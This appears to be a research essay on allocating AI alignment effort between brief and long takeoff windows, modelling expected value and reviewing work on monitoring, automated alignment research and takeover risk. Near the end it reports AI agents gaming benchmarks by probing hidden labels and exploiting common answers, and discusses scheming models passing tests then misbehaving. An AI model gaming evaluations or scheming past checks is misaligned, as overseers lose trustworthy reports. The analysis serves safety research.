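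### When returns are not logarithmic

In 2017, a reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay asked whether the argument depends on how optimistic one is about alignment. The reader had in mind an S-shaped curve, on which the chance of success barely rises at first as more work is done, then climbs steeply and finally levels off. If a fast takeoff leaves everyone on the flat part at the bottom, more work there achieves little. The reply was that this calls for only a modest adjustment, since no argument about the difficulty of alignment is very robust. An S-shape is plausible if work is plotted on a logarithmic scale, but then a unit of work probably does more good towards the bottom of the curve than in the middle.

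Whether an extra researcher-year does more good in a short window than in a long one depends on how steeply the odds of success rise with total work. Suppose that 10,000 researcher-years would give an even chance of success, and that a short window allows 100 researcher-years and a long one 10,000. If the odds rise in proportion to total work, the short window has a 1% chance of success, and an extra researcher-year does four times as much good in the short window as in the long one. If the odds rise with the square of total work, the short window has a 0.01% chance of success, and an extra researcher-year does 25 times as much good in the long window.

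| How the odds of success rise | Window with more leverage | Brief window deserves priority above |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic returns | Brief, by 100 times | 1% |
| In proportion to total work | Brief, by 4 times | 20% |
| With the square of total work | Long, by 25 times | 96% |

Assuming a steep curve means claiming to know roughly how hard alignment is. Someone who is confident that it needs tens of thousands of researcher-years should mostly plan for long windows, because alignment probably can't be solved in brief ones. Having no idea how hard it is gives more reason to favour brief windows. The case for focusing on them therefore depends largely on not knowing the difficulty, and a pessimist about alignment can't simply assume that effort matters most in the shortest and most dangerous windows.

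### Preparation that serves more than one length

Dividing by the total makes sense for work that adds to the total, such as another paper on detecting deception. But a lot of preparation for bootstrapping makes later work more productive. For example, better tools for reviewing AI research might let the same people check 10% more of it. With logarithmic returns, a 10% increase is worth the same whether it raises the total from 400 to 440 or from 2,400 to 2,640. For this kind of preparation, brief windows have no extra leverage and should be weighted by their probability alone.

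The same distinction reverses the result in Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He compared safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with work for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years out. In his first model, work done now has no effect on how much work other people do later:

value of early-arrival work ÷ value of late-arrival work = ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × (total work if late ÷ total work if early)

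Relevance here means how useful today's work will be for the problem people eventually face. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute estimated each term, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, which implies that work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable as work aimed at later arrival.

In Cotton-Barratt's second model, work attracts more work, and a field that is 1% larger today stays 1% larger. The result therefore depends on the probability and on how much work each problem has already received, but not on when people need a solution. The median ratio for existing work was 3. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so late-arrival work was about one and a half times as valuable. He designed the two models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth probably lay in between. He also warned that one person's estimates could favour early arrival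 and another's late arrival. In the first model, the product of the estimates ranges from 0.12, using all the lowest, to 153, using all the highest.

Preparation for one length of window can also be useful in another. If the same share of its value carries over in both directions, the threshold doesn't change, but the choice matters less. Suppose instead that work for a brief window keeps 80% of its value in a long one, while work for a long window keeps only 20% of its value in a brief one. With sixfold leverage, the threshold falls from 14% to 4%. If the percentages are swapped, the threshold rises to 40% instead.

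Work designed for a short window may be more useful in a long one than the reverse. A monitoring system that is ready in six months will still be available after three years, while a three-year research programme may have produced nothing useful if the window closes after six months. This is less true of plans than of tools. A plan to hand research over to AI quickly could do harm in a long window if it led a developer to skip checks it had time to make.

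### A plan built for less than a year

People can also plan for a brief window simply because they expect one, without any argument about leverage. The clearest example is *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner had spent the previous year doing alignment research with OpenAI's Superalignment team. He thought AI might go from roughly human level to vastly superhuman in less than a year, with 100 million automated researchers making a decade of machine learning progress.

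He called his proposal the "default plan" and expected people to muddle through it in two stages:

1. People align the first AIs that can automate AI research, which he expected to be superhuman in some fields already. They use AI assistants to help them find faults in AI work, study whether honesty learned on easy tasks extends to hard ones, build lie detectors from a model's internal workings, read the model's written reasoning, and deliberately try to provoke failures.
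2. If the evidence shows that people can trust these AIs, the AIs automate alignment research and work out how to align their far more capable successors. Developers should be willing to commit a large fraction of their computing power to this.

He also wanted further defences in case alignment failed, including computers cut off from the internet, constant monitoring and models with no training in biology or chemistry. He thought the first stage had a fairly good chance of mostly working. The second stage frightened him because people would have to make decisions with enormous stakes in very little time, using evidence they only partly understood. He wrote that muddling through was in some sense a terrible plan, but might be the only one available.

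Some of Aschenbrenner's predictions have held up well. He expected AI to become superhuman at coding while still lagging at other parts of research. By late 2026, AI could do the engineering for a research project but did poorly at inventing methods and judging results. He also expected AI to take on alignment research, and Anthropic's trials are an early form of that.

The record is worse for one of the methods he was most hopeful about, using a weak model to supervise a stronger one, which he had helped to introduce. Anthropic later had its nine copies of Claude work on this, and their success in that stand-in experiment was a poor guide to success on a production model. That is a serious problem for a plan with less than a year to find out which methods work.

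Aschenbrenner's central expectation, a decade of progress in under a year, hasn't yet been tested. It requires a speed-up of more than ten times, while METR's best estimate for Anthropic in November 2026 was about two times. He also expected billions of vastly superhuman AI agents by the end of the decade, which is still to come. The chapter's forecast of a short window could therefore still prove right, but so far it provides no evidence that the window will be short.

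### Forethought on early and late arrival

Most of the recent debate about leverage concerns early and late arrival, not short and long windows. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, of 2035 and of 2045. People often argue that the earliest date offers the most leverage because fewer people are preparing for it and the risk of AI taking over is greater. Taylor and MacAskill accept both points but think they leave out too much. Later arrival gives people time to build up money, staff and understanding. It also changes how good the future would be if people did avoid a takeover:

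value of reducing takeover risk = reduction in risk × value of the future without a takeover

To estimate the value of the future, Taylor and MacAskill each guessed the probability that the world would avoid each of four other disasters, then multiplied the probabilities together. The disasters were a handful of people gaining control of almost everything, a catastrophe such as a pandemic or a great-power war, power passing to people with bad values, and a failure to reflect on values or to reconcile different ones. For 2027, Taylor's probabilities were 76%, 97%, 57% and 50%, which give 0.21. Her figures for 2035 give 0.27, which is 29% higher. MacAskill's totals were much lower, at 0.044 for 2027 and 0.068 for 2035, but the percentage increase was larger, at 54%.

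This is the source of Forethought's headline estimate that the future is worth 30–50% more if AI research is automated in 2035 than in 2027. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. By the same method, the future is worth 55–90% more with automation in 2035 than in 2045, mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, would probably have more influence by 2045.

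Taylor and MacAskill describe several of the inputs to these estimates as illegible guesses. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the 2027 future look best. They do stand by the method of counting the value of the future as well as the reduction in risk. Even at face value, a 30–50% correction is small compared with the factor of 100 in the original argument, though it could easily change the answer if leverage differs by only 1.4 times.

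They think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now should probably focus on early arrival, because skilled people will be the scarce resource in that case. They think funders should lean towards 2035, because tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend effectively by the end of 2027 and money can grow in the meantime. They estimate that the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would multiply by between two and six from 2027 to 2035. They tentatively favour the latest date for work on making the future better once people have avoided a takeover, because the chance of avoiding one is highest then.

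Some of this reasoning applies to window length, and some doesn't:

| Point about arrival dates | Does it apply to window length? |
|---|---|
| Fewer people will have prepared | Yes, if people and not AI do the scarce work |
| Takeover risk is higher | Yes, because the reason given is partly a faster takeoff |
| A few people are more likely to seize power | Yes, for the part that comes from a faster takeoff |
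| Money and staff have less time to grow | Hardly, because windows of any length can open on the same date |
| China is less likely to lead | Hardly, unless the window lasts many years |
| Funders can hire fewer AI researchers | Yes, if money can't be turned into useful AI work quickly |

Taylor put the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at 22% if AI research is automated in 2027 and 10% if it is automated in 2035. The later date raises the chance of avoiding a coup from 78% to 90%, a relative improvement of about 15%. This comparison is only a rough guide to the effect of a brief window, because it combines the effects of a faster takeoff and a less prepared world. The larger worry about China mostly doesn't apply here, because whether a window that opens in 2028 lasts six months or two years won't make much difference to who leads in chips.

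Funders still have a stronger case than workers for preparing for a long window, though the argument is different. A long window might open next year, just as a short one might, so funders who prepare for it can't count on eight more years of investment returns. The stronger reason is that a long window gives them more time to pay for controlled AI researchers. Forethought points out that once an AI can do a job, a funder can employ as many equally skilled copies as it can pay for. People who can do alignment research today have no similar reason to wait.

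The date when human-level AI arrives is also linked to how long it lasts. Forethought expects takeoff to be faster if AI arrives early, partly because the quickest feedback loop, improving software, is likely to be automated before the slower ones that involve designing and making chips. If progress is harder than expected, AI will arrive later and takeoff will be slower. Someone who becomes more confident of early arrival should therefore raise the probability of a brief window, but the link isn't a reason to give that window extra weight beyond its new probability.

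### How much extra weight?

Ord returned to the subject in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), where he argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident that AI will arrive early or late. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three to 100 years away. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is already doubling the rate of scientific progress. He recommends hedging by giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability, because the world would be least prepared then.

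Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little to prepare for the early arrival of transformative AI. The people already working on AI risk may do too much, to the point of betting on early arrival. His example is a book that needs five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of its value. He grants that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. Even so, he guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains their best option about half the time after accounting for both considerations.

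Ord's five-year example is about arrival dates, so it doesn't transfer directly to the length of the window. The window's length doesn't affect a book finished before it opens, but the discount can be much larger for a project that has to run inside it. If the capability gap is three years, a project that needs more than a year of work with human-level AI has a 43% chance of finishing in time on Forethought's figures, so it keeps less than half its value.

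His general advice applies better here. Estimates of the window's length vary so widely that nobody has good grounds for planning around only one of them. The evidence on leverage also roughly supports giving short windows "somewhat more" weight than their raw probability. The factor of 100 depends on an influx of human labour that AI may replace, and on returns that stay logarithmic even when there is very little time. Sixfold leverage is plausible if people have to check everything, but short windows may offer no advantage for preparation that makes later work more productive. If a brief but usable window has a 30% chance, these figures imply a weight between 30% and 72%.

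## How do the two plans compare in expected value?

Giving brief windows a weight of 30% or 72% doesn't settle how much of the work should go to them. A planner who accepts the 72% could still put all, three quarters or half of the effort into brief windows. The best share depends on how quickly the benefit of extra effort shrinks, as a small model with illustrative numbers can show.

Suppose the people working on AI risk have a fixed amount of effort. They put a share *x* into work that assumes the window of human-level AI will be brief, and the rest into work that assumes it will be long. The window turns out to be brief with probability *p*, which their effort doesn't change. Putting everything into brief-window work would cut the risk of catastrophe by *a* percentage points if the window is brief, and putting everything into long-window work would cut it by *b* points if the window is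 long. Work that assumes the wrong length achieves nothing. A brief-window plan sets *x* to 1, and a hedged plan sets it between 0 and 1. In the main example, *p* is 0.6, and *a* and *b* are both 10.

### Constant returns

If each unit of effort does as much good as the one before, the expected cut in risk is

EV = p·a·x + (1 − p)·b·(1 − x)

With the example's numbers, the expected value is 6x + 4(1 − x), where x is the share of effort spent on the brief window. An all-brief plan is worth 6 points, an even split 5 and an all-long plan 4. Each unit of effort moved to the brief side adds the same amount, so expected value is highest when all the effort goes there.

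The two sides are equal when p·a = (1 − p)·b, which gives a break-even probability of

p = b/(a + b)

The break-even probability is 50% in the main example and 33% if b is 5. If a is 100 times b, it is 1/101, or about 1%, which is the threshold in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument. Near the break-even point, a small change in probability reverses the advice. In the main example, moving from 49% to 51% shifts all the effort from long windows to brief ones, although the two plans are worth almost the same at either probability.

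### Diminishing returns

Constant returns are unlikely for a whole field, because people usually take up the most promising projects first. One simple way to allow for this is to make the benefit grow with the square root of effort, so that a quarter of the effort achieves half of the benefit:

EV = p·a·√x + (1 − p)·b·√(1 − x)

At the best split, the last unit of effort does equal good on both sides. If it didn't, moving it across would help. Setting the two marginal benefits equal gives

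p·a/(2√x) = (1 − p)·b/(2√(1 − x))

and rearranging and squaring gives the rule

x/(1 − x) = (p·a/((1 − p)·b))²

In the main example, the right-hand side is (6/4)², or 2.25, so x is about 0.69. This split is worth about 7.2 points, compared with 6 for all-brief and 4 for all-long. Moving 31% of the effort from brief-window to long-window work loses only 17% of the benefit of brief-window work and gains 55% of the benefit of long-window work.

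If long-window work is half as effective (b = 5), x rises to 0.9 and the best split is worth about 6.3 points, only 0.3 more than the brief-window plan. An even split would be worth 5.7, less than the brief-window plan, so hedging is better only if the proportions are roughly right.

Under this rule, the earlier 30% weight on brief windows means giving them 16% of the effort, and the 72% weight means giving them 87%.

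The square root is a guess about how quickly returns diminish. If the benefit grows with effort to the power η, the exponent in the rule becomes 1/(1 − η) instead of 2. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, put this power at 0.3 for research spending, with a 90% range of 0.1 to 0.6. Their figure describes how research accumulates with each year's spending, so it is only a rough guide to how risk falls with effort. If η is 0.3, brief windows get 64% of the effort in the main example. The ends of the range give 61% and 73%, and errors of this size in the split hardly matter.

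The comparison changes much more if returns increase at first, because a programme achieves little until it reaches a certain size. If the benefit grows with the square of effort, for example, an all-brief plan is still worth 6 points and an all-long plan 4, but an even split is worth only 2.5 because both halves are too small to achieve much. Hedging needs enough people and money to run two programmes at a useful scale, and a small field may not have them.

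### Changing one assumption at a time

The square-root version is the starting point for each row of the table.

| Change to the main example | Best share for brief-window work | Expected cut in risk (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 69% | 7.2 |
| A quarter of brief-window work also counts in a long window | 100% | 8.0 |
| Half of long-window work also counts in a brief window | 6% | 8.2 |
| Brief-window work has only an even chance of being ready in time | 36% | 5.0 |
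| A 20% chance of a window lasting days, taken from both lengths in proportion | 69% | 5.8 |
| The same 20% chance, taken from the brief window alone | 50% | 5.7 |

Some brief-window work would also help in a long window. Let s be the fraction that does. If a share x of effort goes to brief-window work, the long window receives 1 − x + s·x units of effort instead of 1 − x. Once s reaches 25%, the best plan puts everything into brief-window work. At that point, the spillover alone delivers half the benefit of a full long-window programme, and effort spent on that programme would do more good on the brief side.

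Work meant for a long window can also help in a brief one. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda can be useful, because people could later direct capable AI to continue it. Without the partial work, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. If 25% of long-window work counts in a brief window, the best split of effort is about even, and if half of it counts, nearly all the effort should go to long-window work. The argument is plausible for research that mostly involves posing the right questions. It is weaker if AI can't yet be trusted with fuzzy tasks during a brief window, because continuing a half-formed agenda is a fuzzy task.

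If half of each kind of work carries over, a brief-window plan is worth 8.8 points and an all-long plan is worth 8.2. The gap shrinks from 2 points in the main example to 0.6, so the choice matters much less.

Cotton-Barratt preferred a portfolio of separate efforts to a single strategy for both early and late AI. But in the model, the single strategy beats the best split between specialised projects if, in each window, it is slightly more than half as effective as a project designed for that window.

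Some research has to be done in stages, with each finished before the next can start. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, called this serial depth and gave it as a reason to begin early. He was unsure how early, because the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

In the window model, a long delay between starting work and getting results can weaken the case for brief-window work. Suppose a monitoring system takes two years to build, and there is an even chance that a brief window closes before it is ready. Then a falls from 10 to 5, and the best share for brief windows falls from 69% to 36%. Under constant returns, that share falls from 100% to 0%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* similarly warns that many preparations may not mature in time if AGI arrives on the shortest credible timelines.

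Long-window work suffers less from such delays if people can finish it after the window opens. But if it needs many years of groundwork, delays also reduce b. Halving b alone raises the brief share to 90%. The effect of delay therefore depends on which projects are slow.

If no preparation helps in a window that lasts only days, the probability of such a window doesn't affect how the plans compare. Cook and Corlouer similarly tell users of their model to ignore worlds in which success or failure is certain, because those worlds change the overall chance of success but not the best use of money. In the example, a 20% chance of a days-long window lowers the value of every plan by a fifth and leaves the 69% share unchanged.

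This holds only if the 20% comes from both lengths in proportion. A forecaster who decides that many windows counted as brief would last only days should take all 20% from p. Brief and long windows then have a 40% chance each, and the best split is even. If 30% comes from p, the best share for brief-window work falls to 36%. Someone who grows more worried about an extremely fast takeoff may therefore have reason to do less brief-window work.

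There may also be work that helps in a window of days, such as solving more of alignment beforehand. With three kinds of work, each should get effort in proportion to the square of its probability times its effectiveness. If the probabilities are 40%, 40% and 20% and all three kinds are equally effective, the shares are 44%, 44% and 11%.

### Learning the length partway through

Suppose people hold back half of the effort until they know how long the window will be, then spend it all on the work suited to that length. The first half is best spent entirely on brief-window work. If the window turns out to be long, the second half alone will deliver 71% of the long-window benefit. This plan is worth 8.8 points, compared with 7.2 for the best split made without knowing the window's length.

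The difference of 1.6 points is the value of learning the window's length early enough to act on it. Learning it would justify spending up to a third of all the effort. A forecast that is right only four times in five is worth about half as much, and people should then put about four fifths of the first half into brief-window work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that funders support research that reduces uncertainty relevant to decisions. The model supports this in principle, but there is little sign that anyone can produce such a forecast of the window's length.

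The gain from waiting disappears if the held-back effort loses half its value by the time people use it. It can also disappear if people don't learn that a window is brief until it is closing. They will know that a window is long once it has lasted more than a year. Effort held back until they know would then help only if the window is long, so holding it back amounts to long-window work and adds nothing to the 7.2 points.

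Money is easier to save for later than labour. Researchers can't save this year's work for next year, but they can change subject. Forethought notes that people who prepare for early AI could turn to other problems if it comes late. This ability to switch favours doing brief-window work first. The argument is weaker for long-window projects that need an early start, because they lose part of their value if they start late.

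Ord's 2014 essay gives another reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a problem is, the more likely people are to work on the wrong part of it. He thought specific research might be worth less than a tenth as much if done decades early, while building the field or choosing its direction might be worth ten times as much. But at the time he expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. With much less time left, there is less to gain from waiting for a clearer view.

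Cook and Corlouer's spending model estimates how much a warning before AGI (artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI) could be worth. In the model, a single funder controls all the money for AI safety and divides it each year between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. Research and influence make the world better prepared, and the chance of success rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve. In one version, the funder hears a "fire alarm" before AGI arrives. If the alarm comes six months ahead and the funder can spend 10% of the remaining money in that time, the value of the best plan rises by 36%. If it comes a year ahead and the funder can spend 20%, the value rises by 56%.

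In their model, the prospect of a warning makes the funder spend more beforehand rather than save more. This is because they assume that last-minute research money achieves very little, with doubled spending producing only about 4% more research, but that earlier research makes the last-minute work more productive. The modeled warning is also better than any people are likely to get, because the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive.

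Starting safety research early can be better even when people could wait. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses judgements from the AI Futures Project to model an 18-month takeoff with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan asks when a developer should pause AI development for a year of safety research. In the model, pausing at once cuts the risk to 15%, and no later pause does better. The earlier the research is done, the more steps of development it makes safer.

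Gan then changed the assumptions to favor waiting. If safety research becomes three times as productive during the takeoff, it is still best to start at once. If instead half of the early knowledge becomes useless by the end, the best time to start is about two months in, but waiting until then brings almost no benefit. Waiting makes a real difference only when both are true. The best time to start is then about month nine, and even so the risk falls only from 30% to 27%. So the hope that later AI will do better safety research isn't enough by itself to justify keeping effort in reserve.

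A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), compares rules that fix the shares of computing power for safety research, capability research and customers before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. In the cases tested, committing early had little downside unless safety work also made AI more capable. This is somewhat reassuring for planners who have to choose a split now, though the paper examines uncertainty about how safety research works, not about how long the takeoff lasts.

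### Choosing without a reliable probability

Nobody has measured p, a or b. If a and b are equal, the formula gives brief windows 64% of the effort when p is 57%, Forethought's estimate of the chance of closing a three-year gap within a year. With its 18% estimate for a ten-year gap, their share falls to 5%. The size of the gap is itself a guess, so the formula can produce almost any recommendation depending on the gap assumed.

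The published spending models have the same weakness. Cook and Corlouer's has about 40 inputs, and Cook spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". If the median date for AGI is 2030, the best spending rate for this decade in their model rises from about 25% of the funder's money a year when safety is easy to 35% when it is hard. If the median is 2040, the best rate falls from about 18% when safety is easy to 8% when it is hard. In the model from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the recommended rate is never more than 5% a year, even if AGI is likely to come soon. When nearly all the inputs to Cook and Corlouer's model were treated as uncertain, the best constant rate was 4–6% a year.

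One response is to choose a plan without relying on a probability. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recommends listing the possibilities that the evidence can't rule out and looking for a choice that does reasonably well in all of them. One such method is minimax regret. A plan's regret is how much worse it does than the plan that would have been best given what happened, and the method picks the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. Manski and two colleagues have applied it to climate policy, where scientists have several credible models and no agreed way to pick the best.

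In the window model, a split that puts a share x into brief-window work has a regret of a(1 − √x) if the window is brief and b(1 − √(1 − x)) if it is long. The largest regret is smallest when the two are equal. If a and b are both 10, an even split achieves this and keeps regret to at most 2.9 points, while a brief-window plan could have a regret of 10. If b is 5 instead, the best split puts 64% into brief-window work and keeps regret to at most 2 points. Minimising the largest regret favours a split even under constant returns, where maximising expected value never does.

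Minimax regret ignores evidence about what is likely, so it would recommend the same even split if a brief window had a 5% chance. It also depends on which possibilities people list, and Manski grants that decision theory doesn't deal with the ones nobody has thought of. The evidence on window length is poor but not worthless, so ignoring it seems too extreme.

The expected-value model gives a more modest reason to hedge. With square-root returns, an even split always achieves at least 71% of the value of the best split, whatever p, a and b are. Betting everything on one length has no such minimum. For example, if the true p is 18% and a and b are equal, betting everything on brief windows achieves 21% of the best split's value, while an even split achieves 84%.

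### Short windows and hard alignment

The numbers a and b should measure the benefit of effort given that the window is brief or long. Estimates for average circumstances will be wrong if brief windows tend to come with harder alignment problems.

Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard overall, and a full programme for the right length cuts risk by 18 points if alignment is easy and 2 points if it is hard. The average is 10, as in the main example. Suppose also that alignment is hard in 70% of brief windows and 20% of long ones. Then a falls to 6.8, b rises to 14.8, and the best share for brief windows falls from 69% to 32%.

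The same correlation can have the opposite effect. If alignment is easy, companies may solve it anyway, so extra effort may add little. With a cut of 2 points in the easy case and 18 in the hard one, a becomes 13.2, b becomes 5.2, and the best share rises to 94%.

According to Forethought's analysis, takeover risk is higher in a fast takeoff, which leaves more risk to reduce. But Forethought also points out that the most promising defences, which use weaker, trusted models to train and monitor stronger ones, work less well when capabilities increase quickly. So a planner also has to judge how much difference extra work would make.

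### One organisation's choice and the field's

The 69% share is for everyone's effort combined. A single researcher adds so little that their own returns are almost constant, so their best choice depends on which side needs more help. If the field already puts 90% of its effort into brief windows, an extra unit of long-window work does twice as much good as one of brief-window work, even though a brief window is more likely. If the field is evenly divided, an extra unit of brief-window work does 1.5 times as much good as one of long-window work.

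The essay *sentient welfare across three futures* argues that a community shouldn't put all its effort into one future, but that individuals often do better to specialise. Expertise takes so long to build that one career's work in most fields won't reach diminishing returns. Kitcher (1990), in *Division of Cognitive Labor*, discusses a similar conflict in science, where the community may benefit if a minority keeps working on a theory that the evidence supports less than its rival.

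The field can lose value if every organisation follows the same reasoning at once. In an evenly divided field worth 7.1 points, each organisation can see that brief-window work does more good at the margin. If they all switch to it, the field's value falls to 6 points. To avoid this, organisations need to know what others are doing. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* suggests studying how the safety community now divides its effort between early and late AI.

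People also differ in what they can do. Delaney thinks that even if everyone agreed on the forecast, staff at leading AI developers and people in key government posts should focus more on AI that arrives very early, and high-school students on AI that arrives later. For the field as a whole, Delaney tentatively suggests planning for about the 30th percentile of arrival dates, the date by which AI has a 30% chance of having arrived.

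Even a large organisation may do best to specialise. If one controls 40% of the field's effort and the rest of the field splits evenly between the two plans, it should put 98% of its own effort into brief-window work to bring the field's total to 69%. The field as a whole would still be hedged, even though the organisation had committed almost entirely to one plan.

Frontier developers have less freedom to do this, because outsiders can't easily prepare a company's models, computers and staff. If the leading developer hasn't prepared for a brief window, other people's work may be of little use when one comes. Because arrival dates are uncertain, Shah and colleagues conclude that each frontier developer needs an "anytime" approach to safety, which it could put in place if powerful AI came early. A frontier developer has to prepare for both brief and long windows itself, unless outside groups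 can do the slower work for it.

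## Which alignment work pays off at which window length?

To divide effort between brief and long windows, a planner has to know which projects suit each. That depends on how long a project takes to become useful, how much AI can speed it up, and how people would check the result. The table sorts six kinds of work on this basis, using rough judgements for the times.

| Work | Time before it is useful | How much AI can speed it up | How people check it |
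|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on models | Days to months | A lot, until training runs set the pace | Measurement, plus judgement about what the numbers mean |
| Evaluating AI-written research | Months to years | Partly | Trials on research whose answers people already know |
| Theory | Months to many years | A lot for proofs, less for choosing what to prove | Formal proof, or only argument if the question is conceptual |
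| Security | Months to several years | A lot for software, little for buildings and staff | Attempted break-ins |
| Training people | One to five years | Little | Track record |
| Institutions and treaties | Months for an emergency plan, years for a treaty | Little | Hardly at all in advance |

AI tends to speed up the work that is easiest to check. Developers can train a model on any task where they can quickly tell whether the model succeeded, which is why AI became good at coding so early. Cotra told Wiblin that she expects AI to be better at writing a promising plan than at carrying it out over a year, because a reader can approve a plan in minutes.

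### Carlsmith's order

Carlsmith sorts alignment research by how people evaluate it. The goal of some research is to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on coding tasks. Other research resembles ordinary science, where people argue about what a result means but can settle many disputes with another experiment or a proof. Conceptual research, such as working out whether a threat is realistic or whether an overall safety strategy is sound, has no such number, experiment or proof, so people can only evaluate it by thinking and arguing.

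Humanity has a good record of judging ordinary science and a poor one of judging philosophy or predictions about the distant future. Experiments on AI models are also unusually convenient, since researchers can inspect every part of a model and repeat a test at computer speed. Carlsmith therefore proposes an order:

1. Automate the research that experiments or formal proof can check.
2. Have those AI researchers test ways of evaluating work that people can't check directly.
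3. Use the methods that pass to train and supervise AIs that do conceptual research.
4. Use both kinds of research to align more capable successors.

The second step matters most. In one experiment Carlsmith suggests, a developer keeps recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Physicists from other fields then try to reproduce the results with the AI's help. If they succeed, people can get correct answers from an AI in a subject they can't judge themselves. In another experiment, researchers plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and measure whether AI assistance helps those people spot them. Researchers could also train a model on easy problems and see how it behaves on harder ones that people can still check. The results would give evidence about how it behaves on problems that nobody can check.

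Carlsmith argues that people could build an AI for conceptual research without first doing much of that research themselves, just as they wouldn't need to do a lot of physics to build an AI that does physics. He grants that some conceptual advances might be necessary earlier, and that the case for trusting even the first AI researchers is partly conceptual. The weakest point is the move from the second step to the third, because a method that works on string theory, where there are answers to compare against, may fail on the many questions about superintelligence that have none.

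Scheming would make the sequence harder, because a scheming AI could behave well in every test and badly afterwards. Carlsmith thinks people might still get useful experiments out of such an AI, but he considers this very dangerous and would want it to be temporary.

### How much calendar time the sequence needs

Carlsmith gives no estimate. The table makes one from invented but plausible durations, assuming that each step has to finish before the next begins.

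| Step | What limits its speed | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish that AI experiments can be trusted | Repeating results on larger models | 1 month | 4 months |
| Test ways of evaluating research | Trials with human judges | 1 month | 6 months |
| Train and check AIs for conceptual research | Training runs | 1 month | 4 months |
| Do the conceptual research and judge it | Human argument | 2 months | 12 months |
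| Total | | 5 months | 26 months |

A three-month window closes before even the fast version reaches conceptual research. In a one-year window, the fast version finishes with seven months to spare, while the slow version gets two months into the third step. Five years is enough for either. Faster AI researchers would shorten these times less than expected, because training runs and people are the main bottlenecks.

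Researchers can do the first two steps before the window opens, since neither requires an AI that matches skilled researchers at most of their work. Work on both has begun. Finishing them early would cut the fast total to three months and the slow total to 16. Researchers would still have to repeat some of the checking for each new generation of AI, because good behaviour in one model is only partial evidence about the next.

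### What AI agents have done so far

The evidence on the first step is encouraging for problems where success can be scored. The trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Opus 4.8 was part of a larger study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They assigned agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known faults in AI models, one fault at a time. The faults included deception, flattery and leaking private information.

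Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, apply it to a small model for about half an hour on a single chip, and receive a score based on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The agents never saw the test questions, and Chen and colleagues kept one more benchmark secret. On that benchmark, the model trained with the top-scoring method did better than the original model for all ten faults. Methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

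Twenty-eight safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result is stronger evidence that agents can search cheaply, at about $4 an hour against $150 for a researcher, than that they have better ideas.

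The success depended on people having already built good benchmarks. When agents worked towards a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. The earlier experiment with nine copies of Claude had a related problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe how the agents found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On a mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right. Agents also worked out the hidden labels by changing single answers and watching the score. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and new ones appeared after they fixed the old ones.

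Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having ideas and running experiments to designing evaluations. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tested AI agents on one such task, creating benchmarks, and found that people still played a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. A second test in the paper found that current agents can't reliably locate cheating in research. By contrast, Chen and colleagues' agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea. Agents therefore seem to need a lot of guidance when the work includes deciding what to score, but little once a good score exists.

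Some faults have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each test slow. Running tests one after another, a researcher could finish 48 half-hour tests in a day but only about 120 three-day tests in a year. More chips would allow more tests at once, but researchers would still have to wait for one result before choosing the next experiment. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

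### How the plan could fail without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if the agents aren't scheming and people find plenty of apparently good solutions, the plan could end with a developer deploying a dangerous system while sincerely believing it is safe. The developer needs to estimate the probability that the next system is scheming. No experiment measures this directly, because nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and studies of deliberately misaligned small models, and judge how informative they are.

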